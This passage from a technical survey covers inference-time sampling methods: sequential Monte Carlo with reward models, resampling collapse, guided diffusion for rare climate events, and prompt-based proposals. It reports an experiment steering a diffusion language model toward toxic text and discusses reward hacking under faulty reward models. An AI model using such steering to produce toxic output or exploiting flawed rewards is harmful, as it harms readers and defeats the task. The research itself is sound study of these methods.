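An ideal score equals the average of the scores one step later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) measures a score's quality by its Bellman error, which is how far it departs from this rule. An error of $\varepsilon$ means that the score and this average never differ by more than a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. Unlike the distance from $V^*$, this error can be checked at a given text by sampling next steps, without completing the text.

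If $L$ is the largest factor by which the score can rise or fall in one step, they prove that a total variation error of $\delta$ requires no more than about

$$N = \frac{L^6\,H\,(1+\varepsilon)^{6(H-1)}}{2\delta}$$

particles. With $L = 2$, 100 steps and $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 58,000 particles for a Bellman error of 0.001, 12 million for 0.01 and $10^{29}$ for 0.1. When $\varepsilon$ is at most of order $1/H$, the exponential factor stays bounded, and the cost grows only polynomially with length. They also prove that every sampler faces some problem on which the cost grows at least as $(1+\varepsilon)^{2H/3}$, so for larger errors some exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

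Golowich and colleagues seem to require less, since their theorem allows scores that are wrong by a constant factor at every step. The two results are compatible because Bellman errors can compound. An error of $1/H$ at each of $H$ steps keeps the score within a factor of $e$, about 2.7, of the ideal, but an error of 0.1 at each of 100 steps can make it wrong by a factor of nearly 14,000. A score can also stay close to the ideal despite a large Bellman error, and then only the theorem of Golowich and colleagues gives a useful guarantee.

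Zhu and Lu's theorem excludes scores that drop to zero, so it doesn't cover the six-step program. Even if we ignore this and set $L = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula gives 30 million particles, ten times the budget for plain sampling.

### Does a better score give better answers?

The theory is hard to test on a language model because the ideal score is usually unknown. Golowich and colleagues avoided this problem with a task they call prompt switching. The base model is Qwen3-0.6B with one prompt, such as a request for a short story, and the target is the same model with another prompt, such as a request for the story in a particular style. The ideal score of a partial text is then its probability under the second prompt divided by its probability under the first.

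The experiments used 32 particles and texts of 32 or 64 tokens. One kept the base model and target fixed and distorted the score by different amounts, and the sampling error rose as the score became less accurate. Another used perfect scores and varied the target, and the error rose with the average divergence per token, a stand-in for step-level coverage. Sequential Monte Carlo also beat best-of-N and weighting without resampling, and it improved as the number of particles rose from 2 to 128.

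These results support the theory's choice of quantities but not its numerical bounds. The chi-squared divergences were far larger than the number of particles, so the theorem provided no guarantee, but SMC still used the scores effectively.

For mathematics, a small Qwen2.5 model wrote solutions, guided by a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, which is trained to score partial solutions. SMC and best-of-N each ran 100 times on every problem in Math500, with 32 particles or samples, and returned the solution with the highest final score. SMC was at least as accurate on the vast majority of problems, so its higher average didn't come from large gains on a few problems outweighing losses on many. The pattern was similar on AIME, a harder competition.

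They then made the reward model's scores sharper or flatter on ten of the Math500 problems and estimated each version's divergence from the ideal score. Larger divergences often went with higher accuracy, the opposite of what the theory predicts for sampling error. They suggest that sharper scores remove wrong solutions more effectively but also discard some kinds of correct ones. Discarding one of two valid methods is a serious error if the goal is to reproduce the target, but it does no harm if any correct answer will do. Ten problems are too few to establish a general rule, but they are enough to show that a score's divergence from the ideal is an unreliable guide to final accuracy.

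### Committing too early

Resampling can permanently remove the right answer. Suppose a sampler is extending eight partial solutions and only one is on a correct path, but the reward model scores it 0.2 and the others 0.8. If the sampler draws eight replacements in proportion to these scores, the correct one gets no copies 76% of the time. The other seven may get low scores later, once their mistakes are clear, but by then every remaining partial solution descends from them.

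Even with equal weights, drawing 32 particles with replacement keeps only about 64% of them on average, which is one reason to resample only when the ESS is low. Repeated resampling can leave many particles that share most of their text, a problem statisticians call particle impoverishment. The ESS doesn't detect it, because the copies have equal weights. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) describes the same mismatch between ESS and diversity in diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right.

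In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) trace much of the problem to overconfident early scores. They found that a process reward model's scores for 1,000-token partial solutions were consistently higher than the share of completions that turned out correct. Their remedy, entropic particle filtering, makes the resampling probabilities more equal when the ESS falls to half the number of particles or lower. It does this only during the first half of the generation steps, when scores are least informative. An optional addition generates one further step for each particle, uses that step's score to adjust the particle's weight, and then discards the step.

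They tested budgets of 2 to 32 particles on AIME problems and averaged five runs. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with the budgets averaged in two ways:

| Model and year | Averaging favours | Ordinary filtering | Entropic filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2024 | large budgets | 11.16 | 17.06 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2024 | small budgets | 6.99 | 5.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2024 | large budgets | 26.06 | 26.23 |
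| Qwen2.5-7B, 2024 | small budgets | 18.13 | 16.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2025 | large budgets | 21.61 | 28.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2025 | small budgets | 17.61 | 21.96 |

Giannone and colleagues write that the advantage is greatest at small budgets and shrinks as the number of particles grows. These averages show the opposite pattern, and on the 2024 problems the method did worse when small budgets counted most. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of six or seven points is about two more problems solved. The look-ahead step helped further with Qwen3-1.7B on the 2025 problems. The average favouring large budgets rose from 19.1% with ordinary filtering to 23.1% with entropic filtering, and to 27.0% with look-ahead added.

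The method can't correct a score that is consistently wrong. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) takes another approach. After resampling, it restores variety by proposing changes to the copied texts and accepting or rejecting each change with a probability that preserves the target distribution.

*Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) changes the resampling step. Its target is the square of the base model's text probability, so the weights measure likelihood and give no direct evidence of correctness. The sampler keeps the largest weight within 5.83 times the smallest, rather than making all weights equal. It randomly removes some very light particles, splits very heavy ones and leaves the rest alone. On Math500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average number of distinct final texts among 32 particles rose from 13.0 to 15.2.

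Across three models and five benchmarks, this gentler resampling raised the share of problems with at least one correct final answer in 13 of 15 settings. A majority vote, with one vote per distinct text, then decided the final answer. Gentler resampling with this vote matched or beat the earlier method, which picked a text at random by weight, in 14 of 15 settings. When both resamplers used the majority vote, however, the gentler one did better in nine settings, tied in two and did worse in four, so the vote accounted for much of the improvement.

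The new filtering method's largest gain over the earlier one was 10.6 percentage points, from 29.8% to 40.4%, for Qwen3-4B on the GPQA science questions. A single ordinary sample from that model was right 39.9% of the time, so the new method mostly recovered the ten points of accuracy that the earlier method had lost.

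## Steering diffusion models toward rare outputs

When SMC draws every token from the base model, it can only choose among the continuations it draws. Images and weather maps consist of continuous values, so a sampler can also nudge an unfinished output toward a higher reward.

A diffusion model trains on examples with varying amounts of Gaussian noise added and learns to estimate $\nabla\log p_t(x)$, the direction in which the probability density of noisy samples at noise level $t$ rises fastest. To generate an output, the sampler starts from pure noise and takes many small steps. Each step moves the sample using this direction, adds a little fresh noise and lowers the noise level. Guidance replaces the direction with $\nabla\log p_t(x) + \nabla r_t(x)$, where $r_t$ is a reward for unfinished samples. This moves samples toward the good set as they form, so the proposal itself gives that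 set more probability.

Suppose a diffusion model outputs a single number that follows a standard Gaussian, and outputs above 4.75 are good. Their probability $p$ is again about one in a million. If guidance shifted the whole distribution to centre on 4.75, half the draws would be good. Weighted by the density ratio, 1,000 such draws would estimate $p$ to within about 7%. Plain sampling would need about 180 million draws for the same accuracy.

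### Replacing a yes-or-no reward

A reward that is 1 above a threshold of 4.75 and 0 below it does not help guidance, because its gradient is zero on both sides of the threshold. The gradient is the same for a sample at 4.7 as for a sample at 0.

*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* presents a method called DireSMC for events in which some measurable quantity $h(x)$, such as a regional temperature, exceeds a threshold $\tau$. It replaces the yes-or-no reward with

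$$r_0(x) = \log\Phi\!\left(\frac{h(x)-\tau}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and $\delta$ sets how gradual the change is. In the example with $\delta = 1$, the slope is 4.9 at an output of 0, 0.8 at the threshold and 0.2 at an output of 6. The push is therefore strong far below the threshold and fades above it. A smaller $\delta$ brings the target closer to the original event.

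Halfway through denoising, $h$ applied to the noisy sample would mean little. DireSMC instead estimates the finished output $\hat x_0$ from the current sample in one calculation, known as Tweedie's formula, and uses

$$r_t(x) = \lambda_t\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{h(\hat x_0)-\tau}{\sqrt{\delta^2+s_t^2}}\right).$$

Here $s_t$ is the estimated uncertainty about the final value of $h$. The factor $\lambda_t$ is zero at pure noise, where the estimate is worst, and one at the end of sampling.

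### A guided step and its correction

DireSMC runs many particles through the same four operations:

1. **Guided step.** The sampler moves each particle using the combined direction.
2. **Weight correction.** It multiplies the particle's weight by the change in $e^{r_t}$ and by the ratio of the base model's probability density for that move to the guided sampler's.
3. **Resampling.** If the ESS falls below half the number of particles, it resamples them in proportion to their weights and gives every copy the average weight.
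4. **Rejuvenation.** After resampling, it restores variety among the copies with small random changes that preserve the current target distribution.

The weight correction needs no extra calls to the network. Guidance changes the mean of a Gaussian step but not its variance, so the logarithm of the factor is

$$r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}} - \tfrac12\zeta^2\|\nabla r\|^2 - \zeta\,\nabla r\cdot\epsilon,$$

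where $\epsilon$ is the fresh noise and $\zeta$ depends on the step size. Suppose a step raises $r$ from −3 to −2.5, with a gradient of 4, $\zeta = 0.1$ and noise of 0.5 in the gradient's direction. The logarithm is $0.5 - 0.08 - 0.2 = 0.22$, so the weight grows by a factor of 1.25. The reward alone would have multiplied it by 1.65, but the base model makes this move only 0.76 times as often as the guided sampler does.

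The final estimate of $p$ is the average of $w\,e^{-r_0}$ over all particles, counting those outside the event as zero. Multiplying by $e^{-r_0}$ removes the smooth surrogate, which is no longer needed.

### Unbiased, but for which distribution and how reliably?

This estimate is correct on average for any reward path that starts at zero on pure noise, even if it steers badly. The theorem holds for any number of particles and any resampling schedule, provided the guided sampler can make every move the base model can and rejuvenation preserves the target exactly.

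The average is correct for the model as run, with a finite number of steps and an imperfect network. In one test with ideal guidance, the simplest discretisation overestimated a rare probability by 64% with 10 steps and by less than 1% with 1,000. In another test, an event had a probability of 1.72 in 100,000 under a trained network and 1.40 in 100,000 under its training distribution. Reweighting the network's samples, however it was done, would not reveal that 23% error.

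The reward path determines the variance. Without resampling, and with a target that is exactly the base model restricted to the event, the relative variance is $\chi^2/N$. Here $N$ is the number of sampled trajectories, and $\chi^2$ measures how much the base model's denoising trajectories that end in the event differ from the trajectories that guidance produces. Without guidance, $\chi^2$ is $1/p - 1$, where $p$ is the event's probability under the base model. For a one-in-a-million event, this is 999,999, the same as for plain sampling. With ideal guidance, a small mismatch remains because the sampler still draws its starting noise without regard to the event.

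A single run can therefore be badly wrong even though the average over many runs is right. Among the paper's 16 estimates of the probability of an unusually dry July, a one-in-10,000 event, one was 72% too high. The particles that reached the event in that run descended from the equivalent of only five ancestors. Without that run, the relative standard deviation across runs would have been 12% instead of 22%.

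### A test with known answers

The first experiment used a two-dimensional mixture of seven Gaussians, for which the exact probabilities are available. The event occurred when the first coordinate exceeded a threshold. Each run used 1,000 particles and 1,000 denoising steps. The table shows the relative standard deviation across 24 runs in which the sampler used the exact gradient instead of a trained network. The last column gives the calculated value for 1,000 plain samples.

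| Event's probability | Guidance and weights | With resampling | With resampling and rejuvenation | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 145 | 6.7% | 6.2% | 6.0% | 38% |
| 1 in 780 | 8.3% | 9.8% | 6.1% | 88% |
| 1 in 6,200 | 11.3% | 15.0% | 8.3% | 248% |
| 1 in 71,000 | 14.7% | 23.0% | 6.9% | 845% |

Guidance accounts for most of the improvement over plain sampling. Resampling alone made three of the four estimates noisier, and only adding rejuvenation kept the error nearly constant as the event became rarer. With a trained network, however, resampling alone reduced the spread at the rarest level from 21% to 17%.

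Rejuvenation also introduced a small bias. Its moves preserve the distribution the model would have with infinitely many steps, which differs slightly from the distribution with 1,000 steps. The average estimates were 2% to 5% below the true values.

### Hot, dry Julys in a climate emulator

The second experiment used an existing diffusion model trained to imitate a physics-based climate model. The diffusion model generates monthly maps of temperature, humidity, rainfall and wind for a given amount of global warming. The target events were very hot, very dry Julys in the Pacific Northwest at 1.5 °C of warming. Each run used 1,024 particles and 200 steps. The reference probabilities came from about 9 million unguided samples, which took 370 hours of GPU time to generate.

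| Reference probability | Average estimate ÷ reference | Spread across 16 runs | Speed-up (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 320 | 0.97 | 7% | 9 (3.5 to 22) |
| 1 in 4,700 | 0.99 | 11% | 47 (25 to 83) |
| 1 in 72,000 | 1.04 | 8% | 1,413 (854 to 2,551) |

The speed-up is the computation plain sampling would need for the same spread, divided by the computation DireSMC used. A guided sample took 7.7 times as long as an unguided one. For the rarest event, plain sampling would need about 11 million samples, while the 1,024 guided samples took as much computation as about 7,900 unguided ones. These results used resampling without rejuvenation. Rejuvenation made the runs slower and did not consistently reduce the spread here. The reference value for the rarest event is uncertain by about 9% because it is based on 125 occurrences.

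For common events, such as a July in the hottest 10%, guided sampling with DireSMC took more computation than plain sampling to reach the same accuracy.

The form of the surrogate mattered most for the rarest event. Heat and dryness are strongly correlated in the emulator, and the results above used a joint surrogate that accounts for this. A simpler version multiplied separate surrogates for heat and dryness. It was about as efficient at the two less extreme levels, but at the rarest level the spread was 31% instead of 8%, and the speed-up was 156 instead of 1,413. The simpler version guided too few particles to the region where heat and dryness occur together, and the few that reached it had very large weights.

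The Pareto $\hat k$ diagnostic detected this strain. In runs without resampling, the median $\hat k$ was above 0.5 in seven of nine combinations of event and rarity. At the rarest level, the median was above 0.7 for the hot, dry and combined events.

The settings also needed tuning. They were chosen on a hot event and a dry event, each with a probability of one in 1,000, then kept for everything else. Halving the smoothing width used during most of the denoising caused two of the 16 runs for each event to collapse. For the dry event, the average estimate fell to 78% of the reference.

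One experiment estimated how often July temperatures would pass a fixed threshold under different amounts of global warming. With no warming, the estimate was 1.06 in a million with a spread of 40%, while plain sampling with the same compute found no such July in any of 16 runs. There is no reference value to compare this estimate with, because computing one would take around 100 million unguided samples. The estimates also rose unevenly, by a factor of 1.6 over the first half degree of warming and 21 over the next. The emulator may behave this way, or the guided samples may have missed part of the event in the first case.

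### Proposals from the base model alone

Guidance of this kind needs a reward with a gradient and outputs that can change by small amounts. Text in its usual form has neither, because replacing one token with another is a discrete change. Diffusion language models, which fill in masked text, therefore usually rely on selection.

Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026) describe the standard version, Feynman-Kac steering, in *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* and credit it to Singhal and colleagues (2025). The base model proposes each particle's next state. The sampler then predicts several finished texts from that state, scores them, and averages their exponentiated rewards. It weights the particle by this average divided by the previous average. This is ordinary SMC with denoising steps in place of tokens. It works for any reward that can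 be computed, including one from a laboratory test or software.

Every new state is a draw from the base model, so the ceiling $Np$ applies to each step, and the method works best when the difficulty is spread over many steps. If progress were even over 200 steps, each step would have to increase the chance of success by a factor of only about 1.07 to raise it from one in a million to nearly 1.

At each step, nested SMC draws $M$ possible next states for each particle, where ordinary SMC draws one. It weights each candidate by its ratio of new to old average reward and picks one with probability proportional to these weights. It then multiplies the particle's own weight by the average of the candidates' weights. Suppose four candidates have weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.4. Nested SMC would pick the good one 85% of the time and multiply the particle's weight by 1. Ordinary SMC would draw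 the good one only 25% of the time. A fully adapted version of nested SMC calculates the average candidate weights before deciding which particles to copy, so copies of the same particle can continue from different candidates.

Yadala Chanchu and colleagues also correct an earlier algorithm with the same name. The earlier algorithm weighted by the new average without dividing by the old one, so it sampled from the wrong target. In their experiments, average rewards did not rise during denoising with the earlier algorithm's weights.

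They tested the methods by steering a small diffusion language model toward toxic text, which it rarely writes. With four particles, the share of toxic outputs among 150 texts was:

| Method | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% |
| Best-of-N | 2.2% |
| Ordinary SMC | 25% |
| Nested SMC, 8 candidates per particle | 39% |
| Fully adapted nested SMC, 8 candidates per particle | 40% |

Doubling the number of particles helped more than nesting did. With eight particles, ordinary SMC reached 57% and the nested versions about 70%. This comparison matches the number of calls to the diffusion model but excludes the extra computation needed to score eight times as many candidates with the reward model. When the reward depended on 300 tokens of text instead of 50, ordinary and nested SMC performed almost equally, at 29% and 30%, and only the fully adapted version did much better, at 47%.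 A separate classifier that the samplers had not used usually classified fewer texts as toxic, so part of the gain was specific to the reward model used in sampling.

Madhow and colleagues instead use rejection sampling at each denoising step. Exact rejection would set each candidate's acceptance probability by dividing its value by the highest value possible anywhere, which would reject most candidates. They therefore train a second function to predict a likely ceiling on the next state's value, given the current state. For example, suppose the logarithm of the expected exponentiated reward can reach 3 but is about −0.9 for the next states available. Exact rejection accepts about 2% of these candidates, while a sampler using a predicted ceiling of −0.8 accepts about 90%. Candidates above the predicted ceiling cause a small error, which a user can reduce by raising the ceiling, but the sampler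 then rejects more candidates.

On a two-dimensional Gaussian mixture, this method needed one-seventh as many model calls as best-of-N to reach similar rewards. On LLaDA, a large diffusion language model, it needed 20% to 40% fewer calls for a fixed prompt. But the method has to learn the expected rewards from the base model's own samples, and if only one sample in a million is good, an ordinary training set contains none.

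### Quadratic rewards that no efficient sampler can handle

A better proposal cannot always make steering efficient. In *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) study when an algorithm can sample in polynomial time from targets proportional to $p(x)\,e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x) = x^\top A x + b^\top x$. They assume that the diffusion model's gradients are exact at every noise level.

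If the reward is linear, so that $A = 0$, it always can. At noise level $\sigma$, the noising process multiplies each output by $c = \sqrt{1-\sigma^2}$ before adding noise, and the gradient for the tilted model is

$$\nabla\log p_\sigma\!\left(x + \frac{\sigma^2 b}{c}\right) + \frac{b}{c}.$$

The sampler evaluates the original network at a shifted point, adds a constant and otherwise runs as usual. No particles or weights are necessary.

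Sampling can be intractable even when the reward only penalises the square of a single weighted sum. The proof uses the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers $w_1,\dots,w_d$ can be split into two groups with equal totals. Let the base model assign each number a sign, $+1$ or $-1$, by tossing a fair coin, and let the reward be $-(d+5)(w\cdot x)^2$. An equal split has $w\cdot x = 0$ and a reward of 0. Every other assignment has a reward of $-(d+5)$ or less. There are at most $2^d$ of these, and their combined weight is less than 1% of the weight of one solution. If a solution exists, a sample from the target is therefore a solution more than 99% of the time, so a fast sampler would solve the partition problem. That would imply fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, which most computer scientists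 consider very unlikely.

If a list of 21 numbers has only one equal split, the base probability of a solution is again about one in a million, counting the split and its mirror image. With 100 numbers, the probability is about one in $10^{30}$. An SMC estimate of $Z$ would still be unbiased for such a list, but no polynomial number of particles could make the estimate reliable for every list unless those fast algorithms exist.

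The proof needs numbers that can be exponentially large, and Moitra and colleagues leave open whether a sampler could be efficient when the entries of $A$ are moderate. The result also concerns the worst case. Still, the reward has a common form, since reconstructing an image from noisy measurements uses a negative squared error.

Rewarding large squares is easier than penalizing them. The factor $e^{u^2/2}$ equals the average of $e^{zu}$ over a standard Gaussian $z$, so a positive quadratic tilt is a mixture of linear tilts. The algorithm of Moitra and colleagues draws a suitable $z$, then samples from the corresponding linear tilt. This can't work for $e^{-u^2/2}$, because its logarithm curves downward and the logarithm of a mixture of exponentials never does. Even for positive quadratic tilts, the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of independent squared terms,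 and the general problem with many terms is intractable.

### Guidance beyond the reward model's data

DireSMC calculates regional temperature directly from the generated map, so its reward is exact for any output. Other applications use a trained reward model, which is reliable only near its training data. Guidance follows the reward model's gradient and can move samples into regions where both the reward model and the diffusion model are wrong.

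*Stein Diffusion Guidance* (Nguyen, Blondé and Kalousis, 2026) applies guidance to generating candidate drug molecules. A hit had to differ from the training molecules, be drug-like, be easy enough to synthesise and have a good docking score, meaning that software predicts it will bind well to a chosen protein. The true rewards have no gradient, so guidance used trained approximations, which took a one-step estimate of the finished molecule as input. The sampler also pushed toward molecules that were uncommon under the base model.

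Without a correction, the reward models gave highly unreliable estimates of the true rewards. The samples were novel, but many were not drug-like and were hard to synthesise. The diffusion model's gradients also shrank or pointed away from realistic molecules.

Their correction adjusts the estimated finished molecules before the reward model scores them. It moves each estimate toward outputs that the base model considers likely given the current noisy sample, while a repulsion term keeps the estimates from all becoming alike. It then adds the noise back and applies guidance. The table shows the percentage of generated molecules that were novel hits for four proteins:

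| Method | Fa7 | 5ht1b | Jak2 | Parp1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided base model | 0.37 | 4.67 | 1.17 | 1.93 |
| Guided, without correction | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Guided, with correction | 1.16 | 22.69 | 9.17 | 8.78 |
| MOOD, an earlier guided method | 0.73 | 18.67 | 9.20 | 7.02 |

Uncorrected guidance did worse than no guidance on all four proteins. MOOD, which trains its reward model on noisy molecules, also did far better than the base model, so guidance can work without this particular correction. A simpler correction that only adds noise and follows the base model's gradient gave 21.72% on 5ht1b and 8.72% on Jak2, so most of the improvement came from staying close to the base model. The full correction increased the running time for molecules by 85%.

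Importance weights of the kind DireSMC uses would penalise moves that the base model is unlikely to make, but they can't correct a wrong reward. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and every molecule's true reward is 0, but the reward model gives one group a reward of 10. This multiplies the group's weight by about 22,000. A group with a base probability of two in a billion would still make up only 0.004% of the target, but one with a base probability of 0.7% would make up 99%, so even a perfect sampler would return almost nothing else.

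## Changing the prompt or the proposal when the base model rarely succeeds

Changing a language model's prompt changes its output distribution without changing its parameters. This is useful because text has no direct counterpart to the reward gradients that guide a diffusion model. Suppose a new prompt raises the success rate on the programming task from one in a million to one in a thousand. You then need 3,000 draws instead of 3 million for a 95% chance of at least one good program.

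The simplest change is to add an instruction, though its effect can be small. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) tested two prompt changes on models that misbehaved in certain contexts after fine-tuning. On a privacy task, telling the model to distinguish carefully between contexts helped modestly. Adding worked examples of good behaviour from the same domain removed nearly all of the misbehaviour on that task and on other tasks, except for Llama-3-8B on a gender-equality task.

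Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely throughout the text, including wrong ones. Suppose a correct program has one hard token with a probability of one in a million and 499 easy tokens with a probability of 99.9% each, and there are two candidates at every position. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 raises the hard token's probability to about one in a thousand. But it also lowers the chance of getting all the easy tokens right from 61% to about one in 5.6 million, so the correct program becomes far less likely.

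The draws can also come from a different model. If each of its draws takes 20 times as much computation but succeeds a thousand times as often, finding a good program takes a fiftieth of the computation. Alternatively, a second model can influence the first one's output during generation. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used this approach to transfer safety behaviour between model families, which substantially raised the rate at which models refused harmful requests.

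### When the draws need weights

Someone who needs only one good program doesn't need to reweight the samples, because a correct program is equally useful whichever prompt produced it. The checker must still test programs against the original task, since a new prompt can lead the model to solve a different one.

Weights are necessary when the outputs should represent the original target, or when the user wants an average or a probability under the original prompt. The new prompt then defines the proposal, and computing each weight requires an extra pass through the base model with the original prompt. Each weight also depends on the output's probability under the proposal, so an outside model that returns text without probabilities can supply candidates but not weighted samples.

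A prompt can make good programs much more common and still be a poor proposal for the original target. Suppose that under the original prompt, 90% of good programs use a loop and 10% use recursion. A new prompt containing a recursive example produces a good program once in a thousand draws, but a good program with a loop only once in a trillion. The table compares this recursive prompt with a prompt that keeps the original 90/10 split, and with drawing half the samples from the original prompt and half from the recursive one.

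| Aim | Original prompt | New prompt, same mix | New prompt, nearly all recursive | Half original, half recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good program, 95% of the time | 3 million | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| One sample within 0.1 of the original good programs in total variation | 2.3 million | 2,300 | 1.6 trillion | 3.6 million |

With the recursive prompt, 3,000 draws would typically contain about three good programs. All of them would be recursive, and their weights might not reveal the missing 90%.

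### Mixing in the original distribution

The last column of the table uses a standard safeguard. Let $q$ be the new proposal, and draw a fraction $a$ of the samples from the original distribution $\pi_0$. The combined proposal is

$$m(y) = a\,\pi_0(y) + (1-a)\,q(y) \;\ge\; a\,\pi_0(y).$$

If no density ratio between the target $\pi$ and the original distribution exceeds $M$, then

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{m(y)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{a}\cdot\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \;\le\; \frac{M}{a}.$$

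The cap on the weights is therefore the original cap divided by $a$, however badly $q$ covers the target. By the same inequality, the average squared ratio, which determines how many samples are needed to estimate an average, also rises by a factor of at most $1/a$.

For the good programs with loops, the recursive prompt alone gives a density ratio of 900 billion. Taking half the draws from the original prompt reduces it to 2 million, which is the original prompt's ratio of one million divided by one half. The weight is still huge because mixing limits the damage from a bad proposal but can't fix poor coverage in the original distribution. Mixing is more useful when the tilt is mild. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.5$, no ratio relative to the base model exceeds 7.4, so taking a share $a = 0.1$ of the draws from the original prompt keeps every weight at or below 74.

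The cap holds only if the denominator is the whole mixture, so we need each output's probability under both prompts. Elvira and Martino report that, when each proposal supplies one draw, the whole-mixture denominator never gives a higher variance than dividing by the probability under the proposal that produced the draw. The variances are equal only if all the proposals are the same. With many prompts, calculating all these probabilities takes a lot of computation, and they describe a version that takes less by dividing the proposals into groups and using a separate mixture for each group.

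The sampler should choose the prompt once for each complete text, which keeps the factor at $1/a$ for any length. Angell and colleagues used token-by-token mixing, which does not keep the factor at $1/a$ as the text gets longer.

### Feeding high-reward attempts back into the prompt

A model's own attempts can also serve as worked examples. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, study a procedure they call reward-filtered sequential best-of-n:

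1. Draw an answer from the model, given the prompt and any stored answers.
2. Store the answer if its reward is at least a threshold $\gamma$.
3. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the highest-scoring answer from all the draws.

A second version leaves the stored answers out of the prompt until it has collected $m$ of them.

Their explanation of why this helps starts from a simplified picture of pretraining. Each training text consists of a question and several answers, all from the same hidden source, which they call a reference policy. For example, one source might write short answers and another long ones. The training data contain no rewards. A model that fits these data perfectly averages over the possible sources $\tau$:

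$$\pi_0(y\mid x,h) = \sum_\tau P(\tau\mid x,h)\,\pi_\tau(y\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question and $h$ is the list of answers so far. By Bayes' rule, an answer that one source writes much more often than the others raises that source's share of the average. Later draws then come to resemble that source's answers.

In the programming example, suppose a careful source has a share of one in 2,000 and writes a good program in one of every 1,000 attempts. All other sources succeed once in 2 million attempts, so the overall success rate is one in a million. Storing one good program raises the careful source's share to 50% and the success rate to about one in 2,000. Storing a second raises the share to 99.95% and the success rate to about one in 1,000. More examples can't raise the success rate above that, because an average over sources can't exceed the best source's rate. Storing a failed program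 can lower the success rate. If the other sources are ten times as likely as the careful source to write that program, storing it alone nearly halves the original rate of one in a million.

The first good program still takes a million draws on average, and someone who needs only one can stop there. Lowering the threshold to accept partial successes reduces the number of draws. Suppose the careful source writes a program that passes half the tests 20% of the time, and the other sources do so once in 10,000 attempts. The base model then produces such a program about once in 5,000 draws. After the first, the second takes ten more draws on average, and a good program then takes another thousand, for a total of about 6,000 draws instead of a million.

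### The theorem and its assumptions

Let $M_0$ be the number of draws that best-of-N needs, $M_\star$ the number it would need if it could draw from the best source alone, and $\bar n$ the expected number of draws needed to collect $m$ stored answers. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Yu and colleagues prove that the version with a waiting period needs at most

$$M_\star + \sqrt{\bar n\,(M_0 - M_\star)}$$

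draws when $M_0$ is larger than $\bar n$, and $M_0$ draws otherwise. They also prove that best-of-N, or any other method that always uses the original prompt, can need $M_0$ draws in the worst case, and that even a sequential method can need $M_\star$.

In the example, $M_0$ is a million, $M_\star$ is 1,000 and two stored answers are enough, so $\bar n$ is 10,000. The bound is about 101,000 draws, while a direct calculation for this version gives 11,000. The bound is loose because the proof replaces the average of the success rates before and after the prompt change with a much smaller quantity. If the threshold accepted only fully correct programs, $\bar n$ would be 2 million and the theorem would not guarantee fewer draws than best-of-N.

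The result assumes that every answer above the threshold is at least $e^\Delta$ times as likely to come from the best source as from any other, which is a strong assumption about the reward. In the example this factor is 2,000. The theory also treats the answers from a source as independent, whereas a real model might copy a stored answer, including its mistakes.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that when the reward assumption fails, the feedback loop can amplify errors and lead to reward hacking. With the incomplete tests described earlier, about 99 of every 100 passing programs are bad. The first stored program would almost certainly be bad, and the model would imitate it in later draws.

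*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares modeled prompt changes with selection in an exact calculation over five possible outputs, without a language model. The base distribution has an average true reward of 0.31. With one faulty reward model, best-of-$N$ raised the average true reward to 0.68 and then lowered it toward 0.10 as $N$ grew, while a prompt change that could shift the distribution only a limited amount ended at 0.60. With another faulty reward model, a limited prompt change lowered the true reward to 0.04, even though the reward model's average score was 0.87. Limiting how far a prompt can shift the distribution therefore helps against some reward errors but not others.

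### How the filtered method performed

Yu and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-0.6B-Thinking, on four mathematics benchmarks and the GPQA-Diamond science questions. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers, and the prompt held at most three stored answers. They compared the filtered method, without a waiting period, with plain best-of-N and with an unfiltered version that fed back recent answers regardless of score.

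The filtered method was more accurate than best-of-N overall with both models. On MATH500 and the 2024 AIME problems, its advantage with the 4-billion-parameter model persisted or grew at larger budgets. On GPQA-Diamond, AMC 2023 and AIME 2025, the other methods gradually caught up.

On MATH500, with 128 draws per problem, unfiltered feedback did slightly worse than best-of-N on the three easier difficulty levels and much better on the two hardest. The filtered method did best at all five levels.

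Thresholds of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.97 gave nearly the same accuracy, but 0.90 let in too many poor answers and 0.99 left too few to use. The filtered method also beat a version that always fed back the three highest-scoring answers so far, especially at small budgets. On a hard problem, all three can be wrong, and feeding them back reinforces the error. With a different reward model that judged only complete answers, the filtered method still did best, but its accuracy fell slightly at large budgets, which Yu and colleagues suspect was due to over-optimisation.

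These experiments don't test a base model that succeeds only once in a million draws. If only one draw in a thousand reaches the threshold, the method has an 88% chance of storing nothing after 128 draws, in which case it is identical to best-of-N.

### Examples from outside

Stored examples from other tasks avoid the wait for a first success. Lei, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Better-N*, use them in four steps:

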